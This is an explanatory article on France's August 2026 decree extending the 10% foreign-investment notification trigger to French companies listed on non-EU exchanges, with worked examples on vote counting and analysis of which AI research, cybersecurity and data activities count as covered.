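# France's August 2026 change to foreign investment screening, and what it means for AI companies

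## What foreign investment screening is and how France came to do it

Since 17 August 2026, investors from outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) have had to notify the French government before passing 10% of the voting rights in certain French companies. The rule applies to companies that are listed on a major stock exchange outside the EU and do work the state classes as sensitive. The threshold for these companies was previously 25%. *France Tightens FDI Control for French Companies Listed Outside the EU* (Goubeaux, Hewitt and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, 2026) explains the change, which comes from Decree No. 2026-718 of 30 July 2026 and an accompanying order.

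AI was already on the list of critical technologies in *Rapport d'information sur l'évaluation du contrôle des investissements étrangers en France*, a 2025 report by two members of the National Assembly, Jolivet and de Lépinau. The decree did not add it, though headlines such as Boursorama's *Défense, cybersécurité, IA* (2026) may have given that impression. The decree changed the trigger, meaning the event that brings an investment under the rules, for French companies listed outside the EU.

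### Why a state screens investments

Under foreign investment screening, certain foreign investments need the state's approval, which it may refuse or grant with conditions. In France, the official purpose is to protect public security, public order and national defence interests, according to a 2023 question-and-answer document from the Direction générale du Trésor (the Treasury), the part of the economy ministry that handles screening files.

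Foreign investment screening is an exception to the free movement of capital. Article 63 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits restrictions on capital movements between member states and between member states and the rest of the world. As the Treasury explains in its guidelines, *Lignes directrices relatives au contrôle des investissements étrangers en France* (2025), other articles allow exceptions for public order or public security, and separately for the arms trade. A French minister therefore needs a security reason to stop a purchase, and a preference for French owners is not enough, at least on paper. All 27 member states now have a screening system, according to Gide's *Foreign Investment Control in France and in the European Union*, after Croatia, Cyprus and Greece passed laws in 2025 and Bulgaria and Ireland put theirs into operation.

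The security concern is usually that an owner can do things an outsider cannot. An owner can read a company's technical files, copy its methods at a plant abroad and transfer the engineers who understand them, all without stealing anything. An owner can also close a French production line, or keep it open but supply someone else first in a shortage. Jolivet and de Lépinau write that the French system is meant to prevent unplanned relocation, a break in supply during a crisis and the capture of critical technologies by rival powers. In early 2026 the economy minister let American buyers acquire Exaion and LMB Aerospace, two French companies in sensitive sectors. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright reports that the minister required production to stay in France in both cases.

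Nobody outside the administration can really tell how common the danger is. The state's economic-security service, known as SISSE, coordinated the handling of about 340 alerts in 2020, 1,000 in 2023 and 750 in 2024. Its officials told Jolivet and de Lépinau that half of the threats concerned companies' capital and 30 to 40% involved know-how or sensitive data. But an alert is only a suspicion, and the number of alerts depends partly on how hard officials look. SISSE keeps its lists of strategic companies, technologies and laboratories under defence secrecy, and the two deputies could not find out even roughly how many companies were on them.

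Blocking a foreign buyer can also do harm, because many sensitive French companies struggle to raise money at home. The deputies say the state regularly has to choose between letting in a buyer that worries it and refusing that buyer, which could bankrupt the company.

### Shares, votes and control

A company's share capital is what its owners have put in, divided into shares. Someone with 10% of the shares normally has 10% of the capital, but not necessarily 10% of the votes. Shareholders vote at general meetings, where they appoint directors and approve the accounts. One share usually carries one vote, but some shares carry two and some carry none. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and one investor holds eight that carry two votes each, while the other 92 carry one each. That investor has 8% of the capital but 16 of the 108 votes, or 14.8%. The French percentage triggers are based on votes,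 so this investor is past 10%.

The screening rules take their definition of control from Article L. 233-3 of the Commercial Code. An investor has control if it holds a majority of the votes, either outright or through an agreement with other shareholders. It also has control if its votes in fact decide the resolutions of general meetings, or if it is a shareholder with the power to appoint or dismiss most of the board. The law presumes control if an investor has more than 40% of the votes and no other shareholder has a larger share.

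A minority shareholder can therefore control a company. The Treasury looks at how scattered the other shareholders are and how many of them take part in meetings. If the shareholders at a meeting hold 55% of the votes between them, an investor with 30% has a majority there. In the Treasury's view, contractual vetoes over the budget, the business plan or the choice of operating managers may also give a minority shareholder joint control, but the usual protections for a shareholder's financial interests do not.

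An investor can influence a company without controlling it. A French public limited company needs two thirds of the votes cast to change its articles of association, so anyone with more than a third can block a change. If 70% of the votes are cast, a holder of 25% has 35.7% of them, which is enough. A 10% holder can rarely block anything alone, but the argument for watching stakes of that size is that, where ownership is scattered, such a holder may be one of the largest shareholders, whom managers cannot easily ignore and who can keep buying. France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council, an advisory assembly, argued along these lines in 2021 when it recommended keeping a 10% trigger that was then temporary. This argument is weaker than the one about control, since many 10% holders are funds that do not want to run the company, and at this level the state first asks for only a short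 filing.

The triggers depend on where the investor is from. For any foreign investor, German or American, gaining control of a French company counts as an investment, and so does buying a branch of business, meaning a part of a company that could operate on its own. Passing 25% of the votes in a French company, or 10% if it is listed on a qualifying exchange, counts only for non-European investors. The 25% trigger still applies to unlisted companies. The introduction to a Euronews article by Joubioux (2026), *France tightens checks on foreign purchases of 'sensitive' firms*, gives the impression that 10% has replaced it for French businesses generally, but the body of the article is correct.

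### Who writes the rules and who applies them

Parliament set the basic rule in Article L. 151-3 of the Monetary and Financial Code. A foreign investor needs the economy minister's prior approval to invest in an activity in France that takes part, even occasionally, in the exercise of public authority, that could harm public order, public security or national defence, or that involves weapons or explosives. These categories are broad, and the article, translated in French Business Law's *Article L151-3*, leaves the detail to a decree. It also allows the minister to attach conditions to an approval.

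The government makes that decree after consulting the Conseil d’État, which is both its legal adviser and the country's highest administrative court. Successive decrees have filled the articles of the code from R. 151-1 onwards, which contain three tests. The rules apply only if the investor is foreign, the transaction is of a listed kind, and the French company does work the code treats as sensitive (a "covered activity"). Foreign investors include French citizens who are tax-resident abroad and French holding companies controlled by a Luxembourg fund, even if a French firm manages the fund.

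Ministerial orders rank below decrees, and the economy minister can change them without going back to Parliament or the Conseil d’État. The main order dates from 31 December 2019, and ministers have amended it since, for example through the Ministère de l’Économie's *Arrêté du 28 décembre 2023 relatif aux investissements étrangers en France* (2023). The main order sets out the documents an investor must supply and lists the critical technologies, so a minister can change how the system treats AI research fairly quickly. The August 2026 change used a decree to set the principle and an order to name six exchanges, according to Jones Day's *France Expands 10% FDI Threshold to Foreign Listings* (2026).

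Finally, the Treasury publishes guidelines, which are not law. It first published them in September 2022. The current version dates from 29 July 2025, according to BCLP's *Foreign investment control in France*. The Treasury describes the guidelines as a teaching aid, but investors' lawyers have good reason to study them because they set out the practice that, according to Jolivet and de Lépinau, the Treasury undertakes to follow when it examines files.

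The economy minister makes the decision. A Treasury office that deals only with foreign investment prepares the file and proposes an outcome after consulting other parts of the state, including the defence procurement agency, the national cybersecurity agency and the security staff of the health and research ministries. About thirty officials from these bodies sit on an interministerial committee. Their opinions do not bind the Treasury. The deputies heard, largely from the officials involved, that serious disagreement is rare.

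### From exchange control to economic security

The French system grew out of exchange controls, the restrictions on cross-border payments that the state introduced during the Second World War to keep the currency stable. The law of 28 December 1966 made financial relations with other countries free in principle, but allowed the government to require a declaration or prior authorisation for foreign investments where national interests were at stake. Decrees of 27 January 1967 and 24 November 1968 put that power into practice.

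For more than two decades, France had no list of sensitive sectors. Jolivet and de Lépinau trace the first one to a decree of 15 January 1990, which covered public authority, public order, public health, public security and arms. The law of 9 December 2004 then created the authorisation system now in Article L. 151-3, according to CMS's *Autorisation préalable aux investissements étrangers*, and a decree of 30 December 2005 listed eleven fields. Most concerned defence, surveillance or secrecy, such as cryptology and the interception of communications, but the list also included gambling.

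The best-known gap in that list appeared in spring 2014, when the American company General Electric was bidding for the energy business of Alstom, a French engineering group. The government found that the 2005 decree gave it no way to review the sale, so it changed the rules while the deal was still open. The French government's *Décret n° 2014-479 du 14 mai 2014* (2014), usually called the Montebourg decree after Arnaud Montebourg, then economy minister, took effect the day after its publication. It added six activities: energy supply, water supply, transport networks, electronic communications networks, facilities of vital importance and public health. Earlier lists had dealt mainly with work that was sensitive in itself, like making weapons, but the 2014 decree added ordinary civilian services because the country could not do without them.

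The next additions came more than four years later, and from then on the government changed the rules almost every year. A decree of 29 November 2018 added sectors including space operations and the computer systems that the police, customs and civil-security services rely on. In May 2019 a broad business law, the PACTE law, gave the minister stronger powers against investors who go ahead without approval or break their commitments. The decree of 31 December 2019 rewrote the whole chapter of the code and cut the share of voting rights that generally triggers screening for non-European investors from 33.33% to 25%. Blocking a change to a company's articles takes a third of the votes when every shareholder votes, but 25% is enough at a normal turnout. Soulier Avocats' *Contrôle des investissements étrangers en France* lists the press, food security, energy storage and quantum technologies among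 that reform's additions.

The Covid-19 pandemic led to two more changes in 2020. An order of 27 April added biotechnology, according to Hoche Avocats' *Contrôle des investissements étrangers Covid 19* (2020), and in July the government introduced the 10% trigger for listed companies as a temporary measure. From 11 October, an EU regulation also allowed member states and the European Commission to exchange confidential information about particular investments, though each national government still made its own decisions.

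The last general reform before 2026 was the French government's *Décret n° 2023-1293 du 28 décembre 2023* (2023), in force since 1 January 2024. It added prison security and the extraction, processing and recycling of critical raw materials to the activities covered by screening, and the order of the same date added photonics and low-carbon energy production to the list of critical technologies. The decree also extended screening to the French branches of foreign companies. A branch is an establishment with no legal existence apart from the company that owns it. In its 2022 guidelines, the Treasury had taken the view that a branch was not a "French entity", so one foreign company could sell a sensitive French operation to another without review. Since January 2024, a foreign buyer who takes control of a French establishment on the trade and companies register has needed approval if the establishment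 does a covered activity. Guyon and Klein (2024), in *Further Strengthening of Foreign Investment Controls in France*, report that the Treasury justified the reversal as a guard against attempts to get round the rules.

The same decree made the 10% trigger permanent for French companies listed on a "regulated market", but did not define the term. The Treasury interpreted it in its guidelines as covering only exchanges in the EU and the EEA. Goubeaux and colleagues explain that the trigger therefore stayed at 25% until August 2026 for French companies listed only in New York.

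## Which share purchases now need to be notified

Article R. 151-2 of the Monetary and Financial Code lists four triggers for notification. The August 2026 decree changed only the 10% trigger, but an investor still has to check the others, because a purchase too small to meet a percentage threshold can give the investor control.

| Trigger | Investors it applies to | What the investor files |
|---|---|---|
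| Gaining control of a French company, or of a French establishment on the trade and companies register | All foreign investors | Full application |
| Buying all or part of a French company's branch of business | All foreign investors | Full application |
| Passing 25% of the votes in any French company | Non-European investors only | Full application |
| Passing 10% of the votes in a French company listed on a qualifying exchange | Non-European investors only | Short notification, after which the minister may require a full application |

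### Control and branches of business

Under the Treasury's guidelines, the control trigger covers mergers, share swaps and gifts as well as ordinary share purchases. An investor can also gain control indirectly, for instance by buying a Dutch holding company that owns a French laboratory.

A foreign investor may need approval when it first gains control of a French company. Once it has control, alone or with others, it can buy more shares in that company without applying again, and moving from joint to sole control does not count as a new investment. There is no separate trigger at 50% or 75% of the votes, though an investor who passes 50% will normally gain control. Foreign investors can set up a new company in France without approval, but that company may need approval for its own later purchases.

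The trigger for branches of business includes buying "part" of a branch. The Treasury's examples of a part include a portfolio of sensitive contracts, the machines a business runs on, and a patent or even a non-exclusive licence to use one. A single item can be enough if the sensitive activity cannot go on without it. An American or German company might therefore need approval without buying any shares, for example if it bought one essential patent from a French AI laboratory doing covered work. The Treasury decides such questions case by case.

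### Which investors the percentages apply to

The two percentage triggers do not apply to EU and EEA investors. To qualify for this exemption, an individual must be a citizen of an EU or EEA country and also live in one for tax purposes. An Italian living in New York, for example, would pass a percentage trigger by buying 30% of a French company. British investors lost the exemption with Brexit, and Swiss investors do not have it because Switzerland is not in the EEA.

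A company or fund counts as a European investor only if its whole chain of control is European, meaning the investor itself and everyone who controls it. A German fund or French company controlled by an American parent is therefore a non-European investor.

A fund's investors are not necessarily part of its chain of control. An American pension scheme that supplies some of a German fund's money does not make the fund non-European unless the scheme also controls it. The Treasury looks at each fund's rules and at who manages it. According to the law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), managers do not have to name their investors in the first filing. But the Treasury can ask for the names later.

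### Counting the votes

An investor crosses a threshold when its total share of the votes rises above 10% or 25%, so a holder with exactly 10% has not crossed one. The total includes extra votes attached to particular shares and excludes shares that carry no vote.

An investor's total also includes votes held through companies it controls. The Treasury follows Article L. 233-4 of the Commercial Code, which attributes everything a controlled company holds to whoever controls it. Suppose an American group owns 60% of a Canadian company, which has 11% of the votes in a French one. The American group is treated as having all 11%, even though its economic interest might be calculated as 6.6% (60% of 11%). If the group also held 3% directly, it would have 14%.

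An investor can therefore cross a French threshold by buying a non-French company. If a Japanese company bought control of the Canadian company in this example, it would also cross 10% in the French company. The Treasury also considers that an investor who passes 10% in a listed French parent company passes 10% in the French subsidiaries that the parent controls. A listed holding company can therefore come under the rules because of a subsidiary's AI work.

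Investors who act in concert have to add their votes together. Under Article L. 233-10 of the Commercial Code, investors act in concert if they have agreed to buy, sell or use voting rights in order to pursue a common policy towards the company or to gain control of it. Two American funds with 6% of the votes each would count as holding 12% if they had such an agreement. The agreement can be unwritten, and the authorities can then prove it from serious and consistent evidence. Two funds that merely vote the same way are not acting in concert. The Treasury looks for clauses that tie investors together, such as a long ban on selling, an agreed limit on each party's stake or a right to sell their stakes jointly. The law also presumes an agreement in some cases, for example between companies with the same owner.

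The Treasury has widened its view of what counts as acting in concert. Under its 2022 guidelines, according to a summary on JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' publications, the test was whether investors had agreed in advance on the decisions to be taken at a general meeting. The Treasury expressly set Article L. 233-10 aside then, but now applies it in full.

If a European and a non-European investor act in concert, only the non-European one may have to file. For example, if a French fund has 7% of the votes and an American fund has 4%, they have 11% together, and the American fund's purchase can count as an investment even though its stake is smaller.

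Options, warrants and convertible bonds are harder to classify because they let their holders obtain shares later. Under the Treasury's July 2025 guidelines, screening applies when the share purchase becomes certain, not when the investor buys the instrument. On that reading, a fund with 8% of the votes could buy warrants for another 4% without filing, but would have to file before exercising them.

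Jones Day writes that, under the rules as reformed in August 2026, the 10% calculation includes "relevant instruments and arrangements" that may give access to shares or votes. This sounds stricter than the guidelines, but it may only reflect the short notification, in which the investor already had to list such instruments. An investor whose options would take it past 10% has good reason to ask the Treasury before buying them.

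### How the 10% trigger became permanent

Anyone can buy shares in a listed company on the open market without negotiating with the company or its main owners, and a fall in the share price makes this cheaper. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government worried that investors from outside Europe would take advantage of lower prices. The economy minister later wrote in an annual report of the Direction générale du Trésor that he had lowered the trigger from 25% to 10% to protect listed companies from "opportunistic" investments.

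Decree No. 2020-892 of 22 July 2020 made the change, which was supposed to end on 31 December 2020. Guyon and Klein count three extensions. An older Treasury question-and-answer document confirms that the last one ran until 31 December 2023.

In the Treasury's annual report on 2023, the minister justified the permanent trigger by citing geopolitical tension, energy problems, inflation and unstable financial markets, rather than the pandemic, and presented it as lasting protection against the same kind of opportunistic purchase. The Ministère de l'Économie's *Décret no 2023-1293 du 28 décembre 2023* (2023) made the trigger permanent by adding a fourth item to Article R. 151-2 to cover French companies whose shares trade on a "regulated market". It also kept the short notification that investors had used under the temporary rule.

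"Regulated market" is a technical term in European financial law that does not cover every stock exchange. It includes Euronext Paris, the main French exchange, but not Euronext Growth, a market Euronext runs for smaller companies, where the public can also buy and sell shares. The Treasury took its definition from the Monetary and Financial Code's provisions on exchanges and the French markets regulator's rulebook, and concluded that the 10% trigger covered only regulated markets in the EU and the EEA. The law firm Jeantet (2022) found this position in the first guidelines, and the Treasury repeated it in July 2025.

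As a result, a non-European investor could take 24% of a French company listed only in New York without telling the French state, provided the stake did not bring control. If the rule was meant to catch stakes that investors build quietly on the open market, there was little reason to limit it to exchanges in the EU.

Investors have rarely used the short notification. Gide reports that the Treasury received four in 2024 and four in 2025, while filings of all kinds rose from 392 to 418. The number of crossings of the 10% threshold may be a little higher, because investors can submit a full application instead. Some may also stop just below 10% to avoid filing, and the figures don't show how many do.

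### What the August 2026 texts changed

The government published Decree No. 2026-718 and the accompanying order in the *Journal officiel*, the official gazette, on 2 August 2026. The decree first went through the Conseil d'État, according to Boursorama's *La France renforce le contrôle des prises de participation* (2026).

The main change is that the new texts define "regulated market" for the 10% trigger. Goubeaux and colleagues explain that the definition brings in three groups of exchanges.

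| Group | Exchanges | Position before 17 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU and EEA | Regulated markets on the list kept by the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator | Already under the 10% trigger |
| Countries with an equivalence decision | Recognised exchanges in the United States (including those of the Nasdaq and New York Stock Exchange groups), Australia and Hong Kong | 25% |
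| Exchanges named in the order | London Stock Exchange, SIX Swiss Exchange, Toronto Stock Exchange, Singapore Exchange, Japan Exchange Group, Korea Exchange | 25% |

For EU and EEA exchanges, the outcome is the same as before, but it is now set by a binding text rather than by guidelines that the Treasury could have rewritten by itself.

An equivalence decision is a ruling by the European Commission that a non-EU country supervises its exchanges to a standard equal to the EU's. Three are in force, all made under Article 25(4) of MiFID II, the main EU directive on financial markets. The US decision lists exchanges registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, so the French order did not need to name Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange.

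The French rule refers to the Commission's decisions, so its scope can apparently change without any action by the French government. If the Commission recognised exchanges in another country, French companies listed on them would come under the 10% trigger. If it withdrew its decision on American exchanges, the trigger for French companies listed only on Nasdaq would return to 25%, unless the minister added Nasdaq to the order.

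The six named exchanges are in Britain, Switzerland, Canada, Singapore, Japan and South Korea, which all have large stock markets but no equivalence decision in force. Naming the exchanges in an order was a simple way to include them, and the minister can presumably add others the same way.

Jones Day says the new scope covers almost all regulated markets, which is fair for the places where a French technology company is likely to list. Some large exchanges are still outside it, so a French company listed only in Shanghai, Mumbai or São Paulo remains subject to the 25% trigger. It is unclear whether the scope includes AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies. The Treasury leaves out Euronext Growth, which is similar, but the order names the London exchange as a whole. Goubeaux and colleagues expect the Treasury to say more in its next guidelines.

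The remaining provisions make smaller changes. Investors still use the short notification, and the minister still decides within 10 business days, but investors must now disclose more in the notification.

An investor in a French company listed only on Nasdaq now has to make a first filing at 10%, rather than 25%. Goubeaux and colleagues write that the reform "does not alter any thresholds", which is literally true because the code contained both figures before August and still does, but the 10% threshold now applies to these companies too. Nothing changed in this respect for companies listed in both Paris and New York, because their Paris listing already put them under the 10% threshold.

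### A fund that goes from 8% to 12%

Suppose an American fund holds 8% of the votes in a French AI company that carries out a covered activity. The fund wants to buy another 4%, which would not give it control. Whether it has to file depends on where the company's shares trade.

| Investor and company | Before 17 August 2026 | Since 17 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American fund, company listed only on Nasdaq | No filing | Short notification |
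| American fund, company listed on Euronext Paris | Short notification | Short notification |
| American fund, company listed only on Euronext Growth | No filing | No filing |
| American fund, unlisted company | No filing | No filing |
| German fund under no outside control, company listed only on Nasdaq | No filing | No filing |
| American fund with 9% of the shares but 12.9% of the votes, company listed only on Nasdaq | No filing | Short notification |

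The August change altered the outcome only for the American funds' purchases in Nasdaq-listed companies. The rule for unlisted companies matters most for start-ups. A non-European fund can still take a fifth of the votes in an unlisted French AI company without filing, as long as it does not also gain control, for example through the right to appoint most of the board.

No percentage threshold applies to the German fund on any exchange, but it would need approval to take control. If an American company bought control of the fund, the fund would lose its exemption, and the American company would have to notify the French government because it would be acquiring the fund's 12% indirectly.

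The last row of the table depends on double voting rights. French listed companies commonly give a second vote to shares that the same owner has held in registered form for two years. Suppose the company has 1,000,000 shares and the fund owns 90,000 of them, or 9%. All the fund's shares carry two votes, so it has 180,000 votes. The other shareholders own 910,000 shares, of which 300,000 also carry two votes, so they have 1,210,000 votes. The fund therefore has 180,000 of the 1,390,000 votes, or 12.9%.

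Double votes held by other shareholders can also spare an investor from filing. A newcomer who bought 110,000 single-vote shares would own 11% of the capital. If 300,000 of the other shares carried double votes, the newcomer would hold 110,000 of the 1,300,000 votes, or 8.5%, and would not have to file.

If the American fund later went from 12% to 26% of the Nasdaq-listed company, it would cross the 25% trigger and have to file a full application. Dechert and the Treasury's 2025 guidelines both say that having filed at 10% does not exempt it. This is a change from the Treasury's 2022 guidelines, which, according to the summary on JD Supra, did not require an investor in a listed company to seek a second authorisation at 25% if it already had one for 10%.

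### Buy-backs, foreign parents and existing stakes

An investor's percentage of the votes can rise without a purchase. If every share carries one vote and a fund holds 9.5% of the shares, its percentage rises to 10.1% (9.5 out of 94) when the company buys back and cancels 6% of its shares from other shareholders. Double voting rights can have the same effect when a fund has held its shares long enough to receive the second vote, or when another large shareholder sells and its extra votes disappear.

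The wording of the code suggests that a fund must notify even if it crosses 10% only because of a buy-back. The code treats crossing the threshold as the investment and does not require the investor to have bought anything. The Treasury's definition supports this reading, since it depends only on whether the investor's total exceeds the threshold, and its guidelines on thresholds contain no exception for passive crossing. However, the investor is supposed to notify beforehand, which is difficult if it learns of the change afterwards. It is therefore sensible for a fund just below 10% to notify when the company announces a buy-back. If the fund cannot predict its future number of votes exactly, it can give an estimate on the notification form. An investor that falls below 10% has nothing to file.

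The 10% trigger applies to a French company whose own shares trade on a qualifying exchange. A group with a Nasdaq-listed parent in Delaware and an unlisted research subsidiary in Paris does not fit that description, because the listed company is American. On the wording of the code, a non-European investor who buys 12% of the parent should not have to notify.

Under the Treasury's guidelines, an investor who passes 10% or 25% in a company, including a foreign parent, also passes that threshold indirectly in the French subsidiaries the company controls. The 25% trigger covers unlisted French companies, so anyone from outside Europe who passes 25% of the American parent needs approval if the Paris subsidiary does covered work. The guidelines leave some doubt about the 10% trigger, but it probably applies only if the French subsidiary is itself listed, because the code requires a listing and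 guidelines cannot override the code. If that is right, a French AI company that moves its parent to the United States before listing there avoids the August 2026 change.

An investor has to notify when its stake in a French company listed only in New York or London rises above 10%. A fund that already had 14% when the rules took effect on 17 August should therefore be able to keep its stake, and even raise it to 20%, without a notification. It would have to file if it passed 25%, or if it sold down to 8% and later went back above 10%. It is less certain whether the rules cover a purchase signed before 17 August and completed afterwards. Filing would have been the safer choice, because the investor crosses the threshold only when it obtains the votes.

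The same reasoning applies to early investors in a company that goes public. If an American venture fund owns 15% of an unlisted French company that then lists on Nasdaq, the 10% trigger begins to apply to the company, but the fund does not cross it because it already owns more than 10%. New investors who pass 10% after the listing would have to notify.

### What the press reported

Most of the early coverage described the direction of the change correctly but got the details wrong. In a Reuters report of 2 August 2026, *France tightens oversight of foreign investment to protect national security*, Patton wrote that a non-European investor would now need authorisation to acquire "10% or more of the shares" of a French company listed in France or abroad, and gave the earlier threshold as 25%.

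The threshold for companies listed in Paris has been 10% since 2020, so the August 2026 change did not lower it from 25%. The threshold applies to votes, so a fund with 9% of the shares and 12.9% of the votes is above it. It also applies to the investor's total holding, so an investor that already has 8% may have to notify if it buys another 4%. The investor files a notification and needs an authorisation only if the minister asks for a full application.

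The prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, was more precise in the post on X that Joubioux quotes, limiting the change to French companies listed outside the EU. But he too wrote of stakes of "at least 10%" and said that the state would have to authorise them. "At least 10%" and "more than 10%" differ only for an investor with exactly 10% of the votes, though investors do sometimes buy up to exactly a threshold.

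Official summaries can also mislead. A flow chart in the Treasury's January 2025 question-and-answer document gives 25% as the trigger for unlisted companies and 10% for companies on a regulated market, but a company on Euronext Growth is neither unlisted nor on a regulated market. The list of triggers in the same document is clearer because it applies the 25% trigger to any French company.

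## Which AI companies the rules cover

An investor who meets one of the triggers has to file only if the French company does work listed in Article R. 151-3 of the Monetary and Financial Code. The government last updated that list in late December 2023, according to Dechert. The list includes research and development in AI. That entry doesn't cover a company that only sells or uses AI, but another entry may, because of the company's customers or the data it handles.

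### Three groups of activities

French Business Law's *Article R151-3 of the French Monetary and Financial Code* translates the list as it stood before 2024. The Ministère de l'Économie's December 2023 decree contains the later additions.

| Group | Activities |
|---|---|
| Sensitive by nature | Arms and war materiel; the most sensitive dual-use items (Annex IV of the EU's export-control regulation); any work by companies that hold defence secrets; information-systems security for operators of vital importance; certain defence ministry contracts; cryptology; equipment for intercepting messages or capturing computer data; approved centres that test the security of IT products; gambling, except casinos; means of countering pathogens and toxic agents; handling data whose leak could harm any activity in this row or the next |
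| Essential infrastructure, goods and services | Energy; water; transport; space operations; electronic communications; the work of the police, civil security, prison security, customs and approved private security firms; sites of vital importance; public health; food security; political and general news; critical raw materials |
| Research and development | Critical technologies on the minister's list; dual-use items in Annex I of the EU's export-control regulation |

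Dual-use items are goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Annex I is the general list of these items, and Annex IV is a much shorter list. Operators of vital importance are companies and public bodies whose installations the country could not easily do without, such as power stations.

The Treasury's January 2025 question-and-answer document explains that work in fields like defence and security comes under the rules by its nature, while work in energy, transport or public health counts only if it concerns essential infrastructure, goods or services. This condition excludes a good deal of work in those fields. McDermott's *Foreign investment in France*, a law firm's note on the Treasury's recent practice, gives the example of a grain trader, which is outside the rules if European competitors could replace it and its market share is small.

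The Treasury decides case by case which companies are covered. According to the French financial magazine Option Finance (2022), the Treasury's 2022 criteria included who a company's customers were, how specialised its products were, what the products were used for, how easily customers could replace them and how dangerous they were. The magazine welcomed the guidelines but thought the meaning of "sensitive activity" was still uncertain. Jeantet's *FDI screening and equity financings of French growth companies* (March 2023) notes that no exemption exists for companies or deals below a certain value, so even a start-up with five employees can be covered.

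### How AI came onto the list

Bruno Le Maire, then the minister in charge, announced on 15 January 2018 that France had extended its screening to AI and data storage, according to Agence Europe's *France extends its controls on foreign investments in strategic sectors to digital*. The legal change for AI followed in Decree No. 2018-1057 of 29 November 2018, which added research and development in AI and four other technologies. The decree took effect on 1 January 2019, according to ActuIA, a French AI news site, and the National Law Review, an American legal publication.

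France's screening rules had already covered AI research for a year when the reform of 31 December 2019 moved it onto the new list of critical technologies. The National Law Review's summary of the reform names AI among the "additional sectors", which could give the impression that the reform first brought AI under the rules.

Later orders lengthened the list. The law firm Rimon counts nine technologies from January 2022, and the Ministère de l’Économie's order of 28 December 2023 brought the number to ten.

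| Critical technology | Covered since |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, robotics, additive manufacturing (3D printing), semiconductors | 1 January 2019 |
| Quantum technologies, energy storage | 1 April 2020 |
| Biotechnologies | 30 April 2020 |
| Renewable energy production, widened to low-carbon energy in 2024 | 1 January 2022 |
| Photonics (lasers, fibre optics and other uses of light) | 1 January 2024 |

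### The research limit

The AI entry applies only if the company does research and development relating to AI that is "intended to be implemented" in an activity from one of the other two groups. Both parts of this test are open to interpretation.

When Jeantet wrote in 2023, neither French law nor the Treasury's guidelines defined artificial intelligence. Jeantet used the European Parliament's description of AI as a tool a machine uses to reproduce human behaviour such as reasoning, planning and creativity. That description would cover a very wide range of software. The revised EU screening regulation is due to define the term precisely.

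Article R. 151-3 does not define research and development either. In the ordinary sense, research includes designing a new kind of model or training one from scratch, but not buying a licence for someone else's model and installing it. Many AI companies do something in between, such as fine-tuning an existing model (training it further on their own data) or building software that links several models. The case for calling this work research is stronger if the company is working on a technical problem it does not yet know how to solve than if it is following the supplier's instructions for a new customer.

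McDermott reads the current rules as covering only research and development in critical technologies, and expects the EU regulation to add production. In 2025 the deputies Jolivet and de Lépinau proposed adding AI to Article R. 151-3, which already covered AI research, so they may have seen the same gap.

A company can be covered even if most of its income comes from sales, because the article does not require research to be its main business. The Treasury wants applicants to state from the outset whether the French company does any research and development, and to describe its work for each subsidiary and product. Where the research takes place matters more, because the Treasury, according to McDermott, applies the rules to software activities that French entities carry out in France. The Paris sales office of a Californian AI developer therefore does no covered research if all the engineers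 are in California.

The requirement about the technology's use is the hardest to apply. The code refers to research intended for a sensitive activity, which suggests that someone has a use in mind. The Treasury's question-and-answer document uses looser wording, describing research that could have a future application in such an activity. Jeantet quotes the head of the ministry's foreign investment office as saying, similarly, that the office examines AI research at an early stage, before industrial production, on the basis of "possible future applications".

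Jeantet contrasts AI with biotechnology, where investors can be fairly sure that the rules apply. Both are on the same list, but most biotechnology research is meant to lead to medicines or other health products, and public health is already a listed field. AI research has no such typical use. A laboratory that trains a model to find tumours in scans is working on public health, though the Treasury might still ask how essential the product would be. If the same laboratory trains the model to find empty supermarket shelves, it probably isn't working towards a sensitive use.

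The code outranks the Treasury's explanations, so an investor could argue in court for the narrower reading. Few will want to, because a purchase made without a required approval is void. It is safer to plan for the broader reading.

### Other routes into the rules

The research limit does not apply to activities that are sensitive by nature or to essential goods and services. An AI company that has never trained a model can fall into either group.

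The entry for defence contracts covers companies that supply the defence ministry, directly or as subcontractors, with goods or services involving arms, Annex IV dual-use items, defence secrets or cryptology. Selling the ministry a chatbot for routine staff questions would not bring a company under this entry. A separate entry covers companies that hold defence secrets, whatever their products.

The dual-use entry covers making or selling any item, including software, in Annex IV. For the much larger number of items in Annex I, it covers only research and development, and only if the results are intended for a sensitive activity. A company that sells an Annex I program without developing it further is therefore outside this entry, even if it needs a licence to export the program.

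The rules can cover a company that sells finished cybersecurity products. For example, if a company supplies an AI system that monitors a power company's network for intruders, and the power company is an operator of vital importance, the supplier is doing covered work. So is a subcontractor that runs part of the system. AI tools may also fall under the entry for surveillance equipment, such as a microphone system that picks out distant conversations. An AI service that checks synthetic DNA orders against known pathogens might count as a means of countering the illicit use of pathogens.

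The entry for data probably covers the most AI companies, because customers cannot use a model without sending it data. It covers processing, transmitting or storing data if a leak could harm one of the activities in the first two rows of the table. A firm that summarises maintenance records from nuclear plants on its own servers could be covered even if it bought the model from someone else. However, the entry does not include harm to research, so, as worded, it does not cover storing an AI laboratory's model files merely because the laboratory does listed research.

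Finally, the rules can cover an AI company that provides something essential to an operator in energy, transport, health or another listed field. Software that balances supply and demand on the electricity grid would probably count as essential if the grid operator cannot run safely without it, but a program that drafts the operator's press releases probably would not. Running the servers for an ambulance dispatch service may likewise be essential to public health, though hosting the service's recruitment page is unlikely to be. The difficult cases are tools that staff rely on every day but could replace within a few weeks.

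### Software and data centres the Treasury leaves out

The Treasury's annual report on 2025 describes several activities that should in principle be outside the rules. Gide summarises them, and McDermott gives further conditions from the Treasury's screening office.

| Activity | Conditions for staying outside |
|---|---|
| Software activities limited to after-sales service or marketing within a group | No sales to third parties in France; no cryptology or means of interception |
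| Training, HR, payroll and customer-management software, and software for professions such as law and accountancy | No customer in a regulated sector; no hosting, storage or transmission of data |
| Purely recreational or advertising software | Gide gives no further condition |
| Data centres that offer only colocation, meaning space for customers' own equipment | No particularly sensitive clients |

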